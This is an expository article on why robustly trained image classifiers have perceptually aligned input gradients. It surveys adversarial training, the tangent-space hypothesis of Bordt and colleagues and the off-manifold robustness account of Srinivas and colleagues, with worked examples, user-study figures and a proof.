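# Off-manifold robustness as an explanation of perceptually aligned gradients in robust classifiers

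## Robust classifiers, their input gradients and the data manifold

An image classifier is a function, almost always a neural network, that takes the pixel values of an image and returns a score for each class, such as "dog" or "ship". Its *input gradient* at a given image is the vector of derivatives of one of those scores with respect to every pixel value. Displayed as a picture, the gradient shows where a small change would move the score most. For an ordinary classifier, this picture looks like noise. If training has made the classifier resist small changes to its input, the picture tends to show edges and outlines of the object. Researchers call such gradients *perceptually aligned*, a term that refers only to how they look to people, not to their geometry.

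Researchers disagree about why resistance to small changes gives classifiers perceptually aligned gradients. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) proposed the off-manifold robustness hypothesis, on which robust classifiers become insensitive to changes that lead away from the set of natural images. It builds on the tangent-space hypothesis from *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022), which links good explanations of a classifier's output to directions that stay within that set.

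### Gradients and adversarial examples

Write $x$ for an image with $d$ pixel values and $f(x)$ for one class score. For a small change $u$ to the image,

$$f(x+u)-f(x)\approx \nabla_x f(x)\cdot u .$$

CIFAR-10 is a standard dataset of small colour images in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour channels, so $d = 3{,}072$. Many papers plot the gradient of the loss instead of a score gradient. The loss is the quantity that training minimises, and it is large when the classifier gives the correct class a low probability. Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, note that the loss gradient is a linear combination of the score gradients, so most observations about one should hold for the other.

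The formula also shows how to attack a classifier. To this approximation, the best attack that changes each pixel value by at most $\epsilon$ shifts every value by $\epsilon$ in the direction of the sign of its derivative. The score then changes by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute derivatives, so thousands of pixel changes too faint to notice add up to a large change in the score. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the term *adversarial examples* for images that are misclassified because of an imperceptible, deliberately chosen perturbation. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attributed them to the nearly linear behaviour of the networks.

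*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) reports results for a Swin Transformer, a modern vision network, on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. With ordinary training, the network classified 84.84% of clean images correctly, but none when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 4/255 of its range. With robust training, a network of the same design classified 76.86% of clean images correctly and 56.16% under the same attack. The average sum of absolute derivatives of the loss with respect to the input was 3,892 for the first network and 37 for the second. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) still describes robustly trained networks as nowhere near as robust as human vision.

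### Four robust training objectives

*Robust training* here means any method that penalises changes in the output under small changes to the input. Let $\ell(f(x),y)$ be the usual loss for an image $x$ with label $y$, where $f(x)$ now stands for the whole vector of class probabilities, and let $u$ be Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every pixel. Srinivas and colleagues compare four objectives.

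- Adversarial training by projected gradient descent minimises $\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ell(f(x+\delta),y)$, the loss on the most damaging perturbation of size at most $\epsilon$ that a search can find.
- Gradient-norm regularisation minimises $\ell(f(x),y)+\lambda\|\nabla_x f(x)\|_2^2$, which puts a price $\lambda$ on the squared length of the input gradient.
- A smoothness penalty minimises $\ell(f(x),y)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_u\|f(x+u)-f(x)\|_2^2$, which puts the price on the average change in output when noise hits the image.
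- Randomised smoothing minimises $\mathbb{E}_u\,\ell(f(x+u),y)$, the average loss on noisy copies of the image.

The search for adversarial examples used in adversarial training comes from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). Each step changes the image to raise the loss, then moves it back to the nearest point within the allowed distance of the original. Training then adjusts the network to classify the final image correctly.

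Gradient-norm regularisation is much older. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Ross and Doshi-Velez, 2017) traces it to a 1992 paper by Drucker and Le Cun. When the noise is small, it is nearly equivalent to the smoothness penalty. The linear approximation gives $\mathbb{E}_u(\nabla f\cdot u)^2=\sigma^2\|\nabla f\|^2$ for each output, so the average squared change under noise is the squared gradient length times a constant.

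Randomised smoothing has a second half that the training formula leaves out. In the version of Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, the finished classifier also adds noise when it makes a prediction: it runs a base network on many noisy copies and returns the most frequent answer. If the top class wins with probability $p_A$ and the runner-up with $p_B$, no perturbation shorter than

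$$R=\tfrac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can change the answer, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. On ImageNet their best classifier for radius 0.5 had a guaranteed accuracy of 49% and an ordinary accuracy of 67%. The distinction between noise in training and noise at prediction matters for gradients, because averaging over noise smooths a gradient whatever the training was.

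### How the effect came to light

Ross and Doshi-Velez reported an early version of this finding in 2017. They trained digit classifiers with a gradient penalty and found that the plotted input gradients were smoother and easier to interpret than those of ordinary networks. Single-step adversarial training helped only slightly. In a pilot study, 11 people saw the attack's target digit in 16.4% of the adversarial images made against the penalised network and 2.0% of those made against an ordinary one. For photographs of house numbers, the figures were closer, at 46.3% and 40.0%. Ross and Doshi-Velez drew no quantitative conclusion about the gradients themselves.

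Later work cites Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) for observing that the loss gradients of adversarially trained networks are "significantly more human-aligned" than those of ordinary networks. Their paper, *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, appeared at a conference in 2019 and is mainly about the accuracy lost through robust training. They plotted the gradients for handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and a reduced ImageNet, with no processing beyond clipping and rescaling. They also followed the gradient for many steps, far past the perturbation size used in training (forty times that size for one of the ImageNet networks). This produced a noisy version of the starting image for an ordinary network, and an image that often looked like a member of another class for a robust one. They called the gradient experiments exploratory.

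Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, turned this into a method for generating images. They drew a blurry starting image from a Gaussian distribution fitted to a class, then changed its pixels step by step to raise a robust classifier's score for that class. On ImageNet, with a classifier that was only 45% accurate, the method reached an Inception Score of 259.0, against 233.1 for BigGAN, then a leading image generator. The Inception Score rewards images that a reference network classifies confidently, and images optimised against one classifier tend to fool others too, so the comparison favours the method, as the team acknowledged. On the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images, the method scored 36.0 against BigGAN's 7.4 (lower is better).

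Both papers used adversarial training, which left open whether the effect came from robustness in general or only from that procedure. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) argued that it came from robustness in general and tried to quantify it by measuring how closely the gradient aligns with the image. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, named the phenomenon and repeated the image experiments on a network with randomised smoothing. Gradient ascent again produced pictures that resembled the target class, but they often lacked global coherence. For example, one synthetic solar dish consisted of several overlapping dishes. More smoothing noise tended to produce a single object, while less noise scattered fragments of the object across the picture.

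The effect was first seen in older networks, but Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues show that it also occurs in vision transformers, whether they are trained adversarially or with a gradient penalty. Recent papers also put the effect to use. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) uses the gradients of an adversarially trained classifier to steer an image generator towards a requested class, and *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses adversarially trained networks to measure the distance between images.

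### Three phenomena under one name

Srinivas and colleagues point out that the literature uses the one name for three different findings.

The input gradient of a robust classifier at a photograph highlights the parts that matter to a person. Tsipras and colleagues plotted such gradients, and *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* (Ganz, Kawar and Elad, 2022) uses "perceptually aligned gradients" in this sense.

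*Generative ability.* Following the gradient of a class score for many steps produces an image of that class, which is what Kaur and colleagues meant by perceptually aligned gradients. This requires more of a classifier than the finding about relevant features does, since most of the steps start from points that are no longer photographs. Their perturbations had a total length of 40 on images with pixel values between 0 and 1. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image, this changes each value by about a tenth of the full range.

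*Sharp SmoothGrad maps.* *SmoothGrad* (2017) is a way of cleaning up the gradient of a classifier that already exists: add noise to the image many times, compute the gradient each time, and average. No retraining is necessary. It belongs here because differentiation and averaging can change places,

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_u[f(x+u)]=\mathbb{E}_u[\nabla_x f(x+u)],$$

so a SmoothGrad map is the input gradient of the smoothed classifier. The gradient that Kaur and colleagues followed, an average over 20 noisy copies, is a SmoothGrad map in all but name. Adding noise during training sharpened the maps as well, and the two effects appeared to add up.

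Srinivas and colleagues treat all three as aspects of one phenomenon. That is a reasonable working assumption, but evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others. A clear picture is also not necessarily a faithful one. Kim and colleagues cite two older visualisation methods, Deconvolution and Guided Backpropagation, whose sharp pictures turned out to be partial reconstructions of the input, unrelated to the network's decision.

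### Manifold, tangent space and projection

The geometric accounts make "looks like part of an image" measurable by assuming that natural images lie near a *data manifold*, a curved surface of low dimension $k$ inside the $d$-dimensional space of all possible pixel values. Nearly every point in that space looks like static rather than a picture of anything.

A simple example is a circle of radius 1 in a plane, where $k=1$ and $d=2$. At the top of the circle, the tangent line is horizontal. A step of 0.1 along this line ends about 0.005 from the circle, while a step of 0.1 straight up ends 0.1 from it. The *tangent space* at a point is the set of directions in which a small step stays close to the manifold. These directions are called *on-manifold*, and directions perpendicular to them are called *off-manifold*. For images, a slight change in the lighting or in the shape of an ear is plausibly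 on-manifold, while faint static is almost entirely off-manifold.

*Projection* splits any vector into its two parts. Suppose a classifier on the plane has the gradient (3, 4) at the top of the circle. Its tangent part is (3, 0), its off-manifold part is (0, 4), and its whole length is 5. Two numbers summarise the split. With $P_x$ for the matrix that projects onto the tangent space at $x$, they are

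$$F=\frac{\|P_x\nabla f\|}{\|\nabla f\|},\qquad \rho=\frac{\|\nabla f-P_x\nabla f\|^2}{\|\nabla f\|^2}.$$

Bordt and colleagues use the *fraction in tangent space*, $F$, and Srinivas and colleagues use the *off-manifold share*, $\rho$. In the example, $F=3/5=0.6$ and $\rho=16/25=0.64$. By the Pythagorean theorem, $\rho=1-F^2$ at any single point, but not for averages over many images.

Neither number means much without a baseline, because even a vector with no relation to the data has some tangent part. A random vector spreads its squared length evenly, on average, over the $d$ perpendicular directions of the space, and $k$ of those are tangent. The mean of $F^2$ is therefore $k/d$, and $F$ itself comes out near $\sqrt{k/d}$. Srinivas and colleagues estimate the tangent space on CIFAR-10 with an autoencoder, a network that squeezes each image into a few numbers (128 in their case) and rebuilds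 it from them. With $k=128$ and $d=3{,}072$, chance level is

$$\sqrt{128/3072}\approx 0.20 .$$

In squared length, about 96% of a random vector is off-manifold.

The baseline depends on $k$, which nobody knows for real photographs. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that the images of a single CIFAR-10 class have only about 20 dimensions, with a method that tends to underestimate, and $k=20$ would give a baseline of 0.08. The baseline also depends on resolution. When Bordt and colleagues enlarged their 32 × 32 digit images to 256 × 256, which added no content, it fell from about 0.1 to 0.012. Values of $F$ from different datasets or autoencoders are therefore not directly comparable.

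### The puzzle

None of the four training objectives has a term for the manifold. The gradient penalty depends only on the length of the gradient, so it is the same for an image-like gradient and a noise-like one of equal length. Gaussian noise is equally strong in every direction, and an adversary with a limit on the total length of the perturbation can choose any direction.

The adversary with a limit on the change to each pixel value is a partial exception, because training against it singles out the pixel axes. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) shows that this training works like a penalty on the sum of the absolute derivatives, which favours gradients with few large entries. However, this objective contains no more information than the others about which pixels belong to the bird.

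Tsipras and colleagues saw the pattern of the gradient change, which shrinking alone would not explain. A gradient a hundred times shorter has the same $F$ and the same $\rho$, and after the usual rescaling it makes the same noisy picture. Why should such penalties, which treat every direction alike, remove the noise and leave the part of the gradient that looks like an image?

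## The view that good explanations lie along the data manifold

Kim and colleagues gave an early explanation of perceptually aligned gradients. They proposed that adversarial training confines the loss gradient to the image manifold, and that a gradient pointing towards other natural images looks natural itself. Bordt and colleagues later turned the geometric part of this idea into a general hypothesis about explanations and introduced a way to measure it.

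### Where adversarial examples end up

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, had already measured how adversarial examples of ordinary classifiers leave the manifold. They built a dataset with an exactly known manifold by using a program to randomly shift, shear, scale and rotate the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts. For each adversarial example, they searched for the closest image the program could produce of the same letter in the same font. This was almost always the original image, so the perturbation had left the manifold at nearly a right angle. They found the same for handwritten characters, approximating the manifold from each image's 50 nearest neighbours.

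Adversarial examples also exist on the manifold. Stutz and colleagues produced them by perturbing an autoencoder's internal code instead of the pixels. These images showed recognisable changes, such as an 8 without its tail, and were much harder to find.

Kim and colleagues asked whether robust training changes the picture. They trained small networks on handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and CIFAR-10, some in the ordinary way and others against attacks of several strengths. To estimate the manifold they trained a VAE-GAN on each dataset, an autoencoder that learns with the help of a second network that tells real images from generated ones. An image $x$ goes through the encoder and the decoder, and the distance

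$$d_\pi(x)=\|x-\mathrm{dec}(\mathrm{enc}(x))\|_2$$

estimates how far $x$ lies from the manifold. They then attacked every network with perturbations of total length up to 12, in 40 steps, and discarded the attacks that failed to change the prediction.

On all three datasets, the adversarial examples of adversarially trained networks lay closer to the estimated manifold than those of ordinary networks, and the distance shrank as the attack used in training got stronger.

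It is less certain that this result applies to the gradient. Kim and colleagues treat the loss gradient as the difference between the original image and the adversarial one, which is accurate for a single small step but not for 40. Their perturbations were also large. On CIFAR-10, with pixel values between −1 and 1, a perturbation of length 12 amounts to about 0.22 per value, or a tenth of the range, while the strongest attack of this type in training had a length of only 1.6. The experiment therefore comes closer to showing that following a robust classifier's gradient can generate images than to showing that the gradient at a photograph looks meaningful.

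They also tested whether the gradients are informative as well as clear, using two benchmarks for rankings of pixels by importance. Remove-and-retrain (ROAR) deletes the highest-ranked pixels, retrains a classifier on the damaged images, and measures how far its accuracy falls. A better ranking should cause a larger fall. Keep-and-retrain deletes the lowest-ranked pixels instead, so a better ranking should cause a smaller fall. On CIFAR-10, networks trained against stronger attacks scored better on both benchmarks, except that the plain loss gradient of networks trained against attacks of limited total length did not follow this pattern on keep-and-retrain. Scores also improved almost steadily as accuracy on clean images fell.

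### A tilted decision boundary

To explain the effect, Kim and colleagues used an idea from Tanay and Griffin's *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016). A classifier's decision boundary is the set of inputs at which it switches from one class to another. Tanay and Griffin showed that if the data hardly vary in some direction, tilting a linear boundary along that direction can make adversarial examples arbitrarily strong with little or no effect on accuracy.

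A small example shows the mechanism. Suppose each input has two coordinates, $a$ and $z$. The first is near +1 for one class and near −1 for the other, and the second stays within about 0.01 of zero for both, so the manifold is essentially the $a$ axis. The classifier $f=a+tz$, which predicts the class by the sign of $f$, is accurate for any moderate tilt $t$. With $t=10$, the term $tz$ contributes only about 0.1. But the gradient is $(1,10)$, almost entirely off-manifold, and the distance from the point $(1,0)$ to the boundary shrinks from 1 to about 0.1:

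$$\text{distance}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+t^2}}=F .$$

In this example, the distance to the boundary equals the fraction $F$ of the gradient in tangent space. A classifier that is robust to every perturbation of length 0.5 at that point must therefore have $F\ge 0.5$, and one that is robust to perturbations of length 0.9 must have $F\ge 0.9$. Training against an adversary that can move in any direction removes the off-manifold part of the gradient, because that part lets smaller perturbations change the prediction and barely improves accuracy.

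Kim and colleagues conjectured that adversarial training does the same to image classifiers. They tested this on two elongated clouds of points in a plane. The boundary of an ordinarily trained network was tilted along the direction in which the points varied least, and its adversarial examples lay off the data. Adversarial training reduced the tilt, and the stronger of two adversaries reduced it more. Kim and colleagues left a theoretical justification and deeper experiments to later work.

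### Tangent spaces from an autoencoder

Bordt and colleagues started from explanations instead of robustness. A *feature attribution* gives every pixel a number meant to express its contribution to the classifier's output, and the input gradient is the simplest one. They hypothesized that a feature attribution is more perceptually aligned the more it lies in the tangent space of the image manifold. The intuition is that a tangent attribution picks out visible components of the picture, while a perpendicular one describes a change that leads to no realistic image, which a person is unlikely to understand.

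To test this they needed the tangent space at each image, and they obtained it from autoencoders in two ways.

The *generative approach* replaces the dataset with one whose manifold is known. It begins with a variational autoencoder, a type of autoencoder that can also produce new images from random codes. A separate network learns to reproduce the original labels from the codes and the reconstructed images. Bordt and colleagues then drew random codes, decoded them into new images and labelled these with the separate network. Each new image is the output of the decoder for a code $z$ with $k$ numbers, so its tangent space is

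$$\mathcal{T}_x=\mathrm{span}\left\{\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{dec}}{\partial z_1},\dots,\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{dec}}{\partial z_k}\right\},$$

the set of directions in which the image moves when the code changes slightly. The method needs an autoencoder that makes good images from short codes. The best autoencoders of this kind use codes nearly as long as the image, and when $k=d$ every vector lies wholly in the tangent space.

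For more complicated images they used the *reconstructive approach*, passing the original images through an autoencoder and using the reconstructions, with their original labels, as the dataset. The reconstructions are somewhat blurry. In both approaches $F$ is the manifold of the decoder's outputs, which only approximates the set of real photographs.

They used the generative approach for handwritten digits at two sizes (MNIST32 and MNIST256), and the reconstructive approach for CIFAR-10, chest X-rays with and without pneumonia, and photographs of retinas with and without diabetic damage. The remaining dataset, EMNIST128, contains handwritten characters in 60 classes at 128 × 128 pixels. The dimensions determine the chance level of $F$.

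| Dataset | Pixel values $d$ | Code length $k$ | Chance level $\sqrt{k/d}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST32 | 1,024 | 10 | 0.10 |
| MNIST256 | 65,536 | 10 | 0.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 144 | 0.22 |
| Chest X-rays | 57,344 | 7,168 | 0.35 |
| Retina photographs | 150,528 | 6,272 | 0.20 |

### How much of an attribution is tangent

They compared the plain gradient with SmoothGrad and two other attributions that anyone can compute from a finished classifier. Input × Gradient multiplies each derivative by the value of its pixel. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference image $x'$, often a black one, to the image $x$, and multiplies by the difference between the two:

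$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x'+t(x-x')\big)\,dt .$$

One experiment on MNIST32 used a classifier more than 99% accurate and split each attribution into a part tangent to the data manifold and a part perpendicular to it. In the plots, the tangent part often highlighted strokes relevant to the predicted digit, and the perpendicular part was a scatter of unrelated spots.

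On MNIST32, the mean fraction in tangent space was 0.31 for the plain gradient and 0.40 for Input × Gradient, against a chance level of 0.10. They report that on all six datasets, every attribution exceeded chance and the plain gradient had the lowest fraction. They repeated the entire MNIST32 pipeline ten times, starting with a new autoencoder each time. The methods ranked in the same order in nine runs, and in the tenth no other method improved on the plain gradient.

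The X-ray result is doubtful. Bordt and colleagues put the chance level at 0.20, but the dimensions they report give 0.35. Their plotted fractions run from about 0.15 to 0.40, so much of that range would be below chance.

Adversarial training made a much larger difference than any choice of attribution method. On MNIST32, training against attacks of limited total length raised the mean $F$ of the plain gradient from 0.31 to 0.68. Adversarial training also made the gradient more tangent to the manifold on the other three datasets, CIFAR-10, X-rays and retina photographs. However, at an image with $F=0.68$, more than half of the squared length of the robust gradient is still perpendicular to the manifold, since $1-0.68^2\approx 0.54$. At $F=0.31$, the mean for the ordinarily trained network, the perpendicular share is about 0.90.

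Peng, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, used the same measure on face-recognition networks in a study of privacy. Two ordinarily trained networks scored about 0.15 and 0.18, barely above random vectors. The team then trained the networks further with an extra term that rewards a high $F$, taking the tangent spaces from the autoencoder of the image generator Stable Diffusion. As $F$ rose, the plotted gradients showed more recognisable facial structure. This tests the hypothesis more strongly than comparing existing attributions does, because the team changed the alignment and observed the effect on appearance, though they judged appearance from the pictures without a user study. In one network, test accuracy fell from 96.5% to 91.8% as $F$ rose from 0.175 to 0.406.

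### The user study

Bordt and colleagues asked 30 students, most without experience in machine learning, to compare pairs of pictures. For each pair, the students could choose either picture or call the two similar.

| Comparison | Decisions | Chose lower $F$ | Chose higher $F$ | Mean $F$, lower and higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: perpendicular part against tangent part | 600 | 0 | 580 | 0 and 1 |
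| Digits: two attributions for the same image | 600 | 143 | 315 | 0.32 and 0.38 |
| CIFAR-10: gradient against Input × Gradient | 300 | 36 | 217 | 0.27 and 0.43 |

Participants judged which picture was more structured for the digits and which better highlighted the object for CIFAR-10. Their preference for the higher fraction was statistically significant in all three comparisons ($p<0.01$).

The 580-to-0 result clearly shows that the tangent part of an attribution looks more structured than the perpendicular part. Comparing two whole attributions tests the hypothesis more directly, and the effect there was weaker. The students chose the more tangent picture in just over half of their decisions, for a difference in $F$ of 0.06.

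The CIFAR-10 comparison is confounded because Input × Gradient multiplies the derivatives by the image, so its map contains a trace of the image whatever the classifier has learned. Students who preferred it may have recognised the frog from the photograph rather than from the gradient. The 300 decisions are also not independent, because they came from 30 people judging a pool of only 15 cases. In the 2022 version, Bordt and colleagues concluded that people perceive attributions that are more tangent to the data manifold as more structured and explanatory. The main claim of the 2023 workshop version is only about perceptual alignment, which fits the evidence better.

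### Alignment during training

Even if tangent gradients look better, ordinary training does not necessarily produce them as a by-product of good classification. Bordt and colleagues tracked $F$ during training on MNIST32. At initialisation, the gradient was no more tangent than expected by chance. $F$ rose quickly early in training, then declined as the network fitted the labels more closely. With adversarial training, $F$ did not decline.

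An ordinary network has relatively well-aligned gradients at one stage of training and loses them later, so one effect of adversarial training may be to preserve an alignment that appears anyway. Bordt and colleagues also trained a network on random labels, and concluded that networks learn some properties of the manifold from the images alone. The curves come from one small network trained on generated digits, however, and do not show why fitting the labels should increase off-manifold sensitivity. One possible reason, based on the tilted boundary, is that a network can easily use directions in which the data hardly vary to fit the last few difficult examples.

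They also proved that perfect generalisation does not guarantee that gradients align with the manifold. For every dimension $d>1$, they constructed a manifold, a labelled distribution on it, and a classifier with zero test error whose gradient is in the tangent space with probability above 0.49 and perpendicular to it with probability above 0.49.

In two dimensions the manifold is the outline of a square with rounded corners. The label depends only on the horizontal coordinate $x_1$: one class on the left half, the other on the right, with a thin strip around the middle left empty. The classifier is a two-layer network with the largest possible margin between the classes, so its boundary is the vertical line through the centre. Its gradient is

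$$\nabla_x f=\left(\frac{1}{2\sqrt{1+\epsilon^2}},\,0\right)$$

at every data point, where $\epsilon$ is half the width of the empty strip. The gradient is horizontal everywhere, but the manifold is not. On the top and bottom of the square the outline runs horizontally and $F=1$. On the left and right sides it runs vertically and $F=0$. Each pair of sides makes up half of the outline.

In higher dimensions, the manifold is a closed curve along the edges of a cube. The curve alternates between steps in the first coordinate, which separates the classes, and steps in the other coordinates. A detour at the end keeps half of its length along the first coordinate and half perpendicular to it.

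The example also shows a limit of the tilted-boundary explanation. The boundary here is not tilted, and where it crosses the outline, on the top and bottom sides, the gradient is tangent to the outline, as Kim and colleagues would predict. But on the left and right sides the gradient is entirely off-manifold, because the label does not change along the outline there while the network's output still varies with the distance to the boundary. An untilted boundary therefore ensures tangent gradients only near where the classes meet.

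The theorem proves that such cases exist, but not that photographs are one of them. Peng and colleagues provide some evidence on this from face-recognition networks. They found that $F$ stayed roughly level across ordinary networks of different accuracy, so in their setting more accurate networks did not have gradients more tangent to the data manifold.

### Why alignment is necessary but not sufficient

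Bordt and colleagues conclude that an explanation must be related to both the model and the structure of the data, and that alignment with the tangent space relates it only to the data. Their example is an algorithm that returns a random vector from the tangent space at each image. The output looks structured, since every tangent direction is a plausible change to the image, but it has no connection with the classifier. A standard sanity check for explanations would reject this algorithm, because its output would stay the same if someone replaced the classifier's weights with random numbers.

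One of their own experiments illustrates the gap. They ranked pixels by how much of a change to each pixel alone lies in the tangent space. This ranking uses no classifier, yet on MNIST32 it scored better on remove-and-retrain than the gradient or any of the other attributions. As they point out, it would fail on images that contain a second object irrelevant to the label, since the tangent space includes changes to both objects. The result also weakens the evidence from Kim and colleagues that adversarial training makes gradients reflect what a network has learned, because a higher score on the benchmark may only mean that a gradient follows the data more closely.

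The claim that alignment is necessary is more contentious. Bordt and colleagues hold that an attribution without a meaningful relationship to the data is not an explanation, even when it is highly salient to the model. That is reasonable if an explanation has to be something a person can understand. But an ordinary classifier is sensitive to off-manifold directions, and adversarial attacks exploit this. Someone who wants to know why a classifier fails under attack needs the perpendicular part of the gradient, and an attribution that leaves it out hides this sensitivity. The disagreement is about what explanations are for, and measurements of $F$ cannot settle it.

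Several later methods apply this view by aligning the attribution with the data manifold, without changing the classifier. In *Manifold Integrated Gradients*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2024) replaced the straight line in Integrated Gradients with a shortest path along the manifold, and reported more intuitive maps that are harder to manipulate. *Manifold-Aligned Guided Integrated Gradients for Reliable Feature Attribution* builds such paths from the codes of an autoencoder. In *Tangentially Aligned Integrated Gradients for User-Friendly Explanations*, Simpson, Costanza and colleagues (2025) observe that a path that stays near the manifold does not guarantee an attribution tangent to the manifold at the image itself. They instead search for the reference image that makes the attribution as tangent as possible.

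On three example images, Simpson and colleagues' search raised $F^2$ to between 0.92 and 0.95, while four customary reference images gave between 0.05 and 0.24. Because the search maximised alignment, the high values are evidence that it worked, but not that the attributions describe the classifier better. They also compare $F^2$ with the wrong chance level, $\sqrt{k/d}$, which is the chance level of $F$. On CIFAR-10 this puts a random vector at about 0.22, and they conclude that the customary choices fall far below it. The correct chance level for $F^2$ is $k/d$, or about 0.05.

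## The view that robust models ignore directions off the manifold

Bordt and colleagues showed that adversarial training turns gradients towards the tangent space, but the tangent-space hypothesis does not explain why. Srinivas and colleagues, including Bordt, proposed an explanation at NeurIPS 2023. They argue that robust training makes a classifier insensitive to input changes that move off the manifold, so its gradient has to lie close to the tangent space.

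### Two theorems and two hypotheses

The account consists of four claims. "On a manifold" is shorthand here for "in its tangent space".

1. *The equivalence (theorem).* For very small noise, a model is insensitive to off-manifold noise to exactly the degree that its gradient lies on the manifold.
2. *The Bayes-optimal gradient (theorem).* The gradients of the Bayes-optimal classifier, which outputs the true probability of each label given the image, lie on the *signal manifold*. The signal is the part of an image that carries information about the label, such as the bird in a photograph of a bird, and the signal manifold is the surface that these parts form on their own.
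3. *The effect of robust training (hypothesis).* Robustly trained models are insensitive to noise off the signal manifold.
4. *Appearance (hypothesis).* Input gradients are perceptually aligned if and only if they lie on the signal manifold.

The inference from robust training to clear gradients uses only three of these claims. Robust training removes off-manifold sensitivity, so the gradient lies near the signal manifold and therefore looks meaningful. The theorem about the Bayes-optimal classifier is instead the reason for choosing the signal manifold over the data manifold, and Srinivas and colleagues say it inspired the hypothesis about appearance. Combined with the equivalence, the theorem also implies that the best possible classifier is insensitive to off-manifold noise, so a robust network would resemble it in that respect.

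The two steps that concern trained networks or human perception are therefore hypotheses. Srinivas and colleagues give two informal arguments and several experiments for the effect of robust training, but acknowledge having no rigorous theoretical explanation of it.

### The two definitions

Let $x$ be a point on the manifold and $Q_x=I-P_x$ the matrix that keeps only the off-manifold part of a vector, where $P_x$ again projects onto the tangent space. Let $u$ be random noise and $u_{\text{off}}=Q_xu$ its off-manifold part. A model $f$ with a single output is *$\rho_1$-off-manifold robust* if

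$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2}{\mathbb{E}\,(f(x+u)-f(x))^2}\le\rho_1 ,$$

and it has *$\rho_2$-on-manifold aligned gradients* if

$$\frac{\|\nabla f(x)-P_x\nabla f(x)\|^2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2}\le\rho_2 .$$

The first inequality compares the average squared change in the output when only the off-manifold part of the noise is added to an image with the change when all of the noise is added to the same image. The left side of the second inequality is the off-manifold share $\rho$.

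Srinivas and colleagues also read the first definition as comparing off-manifold with on-manifold noise, with the factor $\rho_1/(1-\rho_1)$. This factor is below 1 only if $\rho_1$ is below one half, so a model can satisfy the definition with $\rho_1=0.8$ even if its squared change is four times as large under off-manifold noise as under on-manifold noise.

The property is also relative, since rescaling a model's output leaves both ratios unchanged. A model with a tiny gradient that points entirely off the manifold is very robust in the ordinary sense but has the worst possible share, $\rho=1$.

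### Proof of the equivalence

The theorem assumes Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ in every pixel and takes the limit as $\sigma$ goes to zero. Here $g$ is the gradient at $x$, and $P$ and $Q$ are the two projections at $x$.

1. *Linearise the output.* A Taylor expansion gives $f(x+u)-f(x)=g\cdot u$ plus an error of order $\|u\|^2$. The noise scales with $\sigma$, so the squared change equals $(g\cdot u)^2$, which is of order $\sigma^2$, plus terms of order $\sigma^3$ and higher.

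2. *Average over all noise.* The covariance matrix of the noise is $\mathbb{E}[uu^\top]=\sigma^2I$. Hence
$$\mathbb{E}(g\cdot u)^2=g^\top\mathbb{E}[uu^\top]\,g=\sigma^2\|g\|^2 .$$

3. *Average over off-manifold noise.* Projection changes the covariance to $\mathbb{E}[(Qu)(Qu)^\top]=\sigma^2QQ^\top=\sigma^2Q$, because $Q$ is symmetric and applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once. The projected noise still has variance $\sigma^2$ in every off-manifold direction, and has none in the tangent directions. Hence
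$$\mathbb{E}(g\cdot Qu)^2=\sigma^2\,g^\top Qg=\sigma^2\|Qg\|^2 .$$

4. *Divide.* The factor $\sigma^2$ cancels, and the higher-order terms vanish in the limit:
$$\lim_{\sigma\to0}\frac{\mathbb{E}\,(f(x+Qu)-f(x))^2}{\mathbb{E}\,(f(x+u)-f(x))^2}=\frac{\|Qg\|^2}{\|g\|^2}=\rho .$$

Since $Qg=g-Pg$, the right side is the quantity in the definition of gradient alignment. A bound on either side is therefore a bound on the other, with $\rho_1=\rho_2$.

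The proof requires a differentiable output with a non-zero gradient but no assumptions about images or training, and $P$ can project onto any subspace. The theorem therefore applies to both the data manifold and the signal manifold, and to fragile networks as well as robust ones. It also does not identify a cause of gradient alignment, because for tiny perturbations the gradient completely describes a model's sensitivity. Off-manifold robustness and gradient alignment are then the same property, measured either by adding noise or by differentiating.

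### A worked example

Take a plane in which the tangent direction is the first axis, and a model with gradient $(3,1)$.

By projection, the tangent part is $(3,0)$ and the off-manifold part is $(0,1)$, so

$$\rho=\frac{1^2}{3^2+1^2}=\frac{1}{10}.$$

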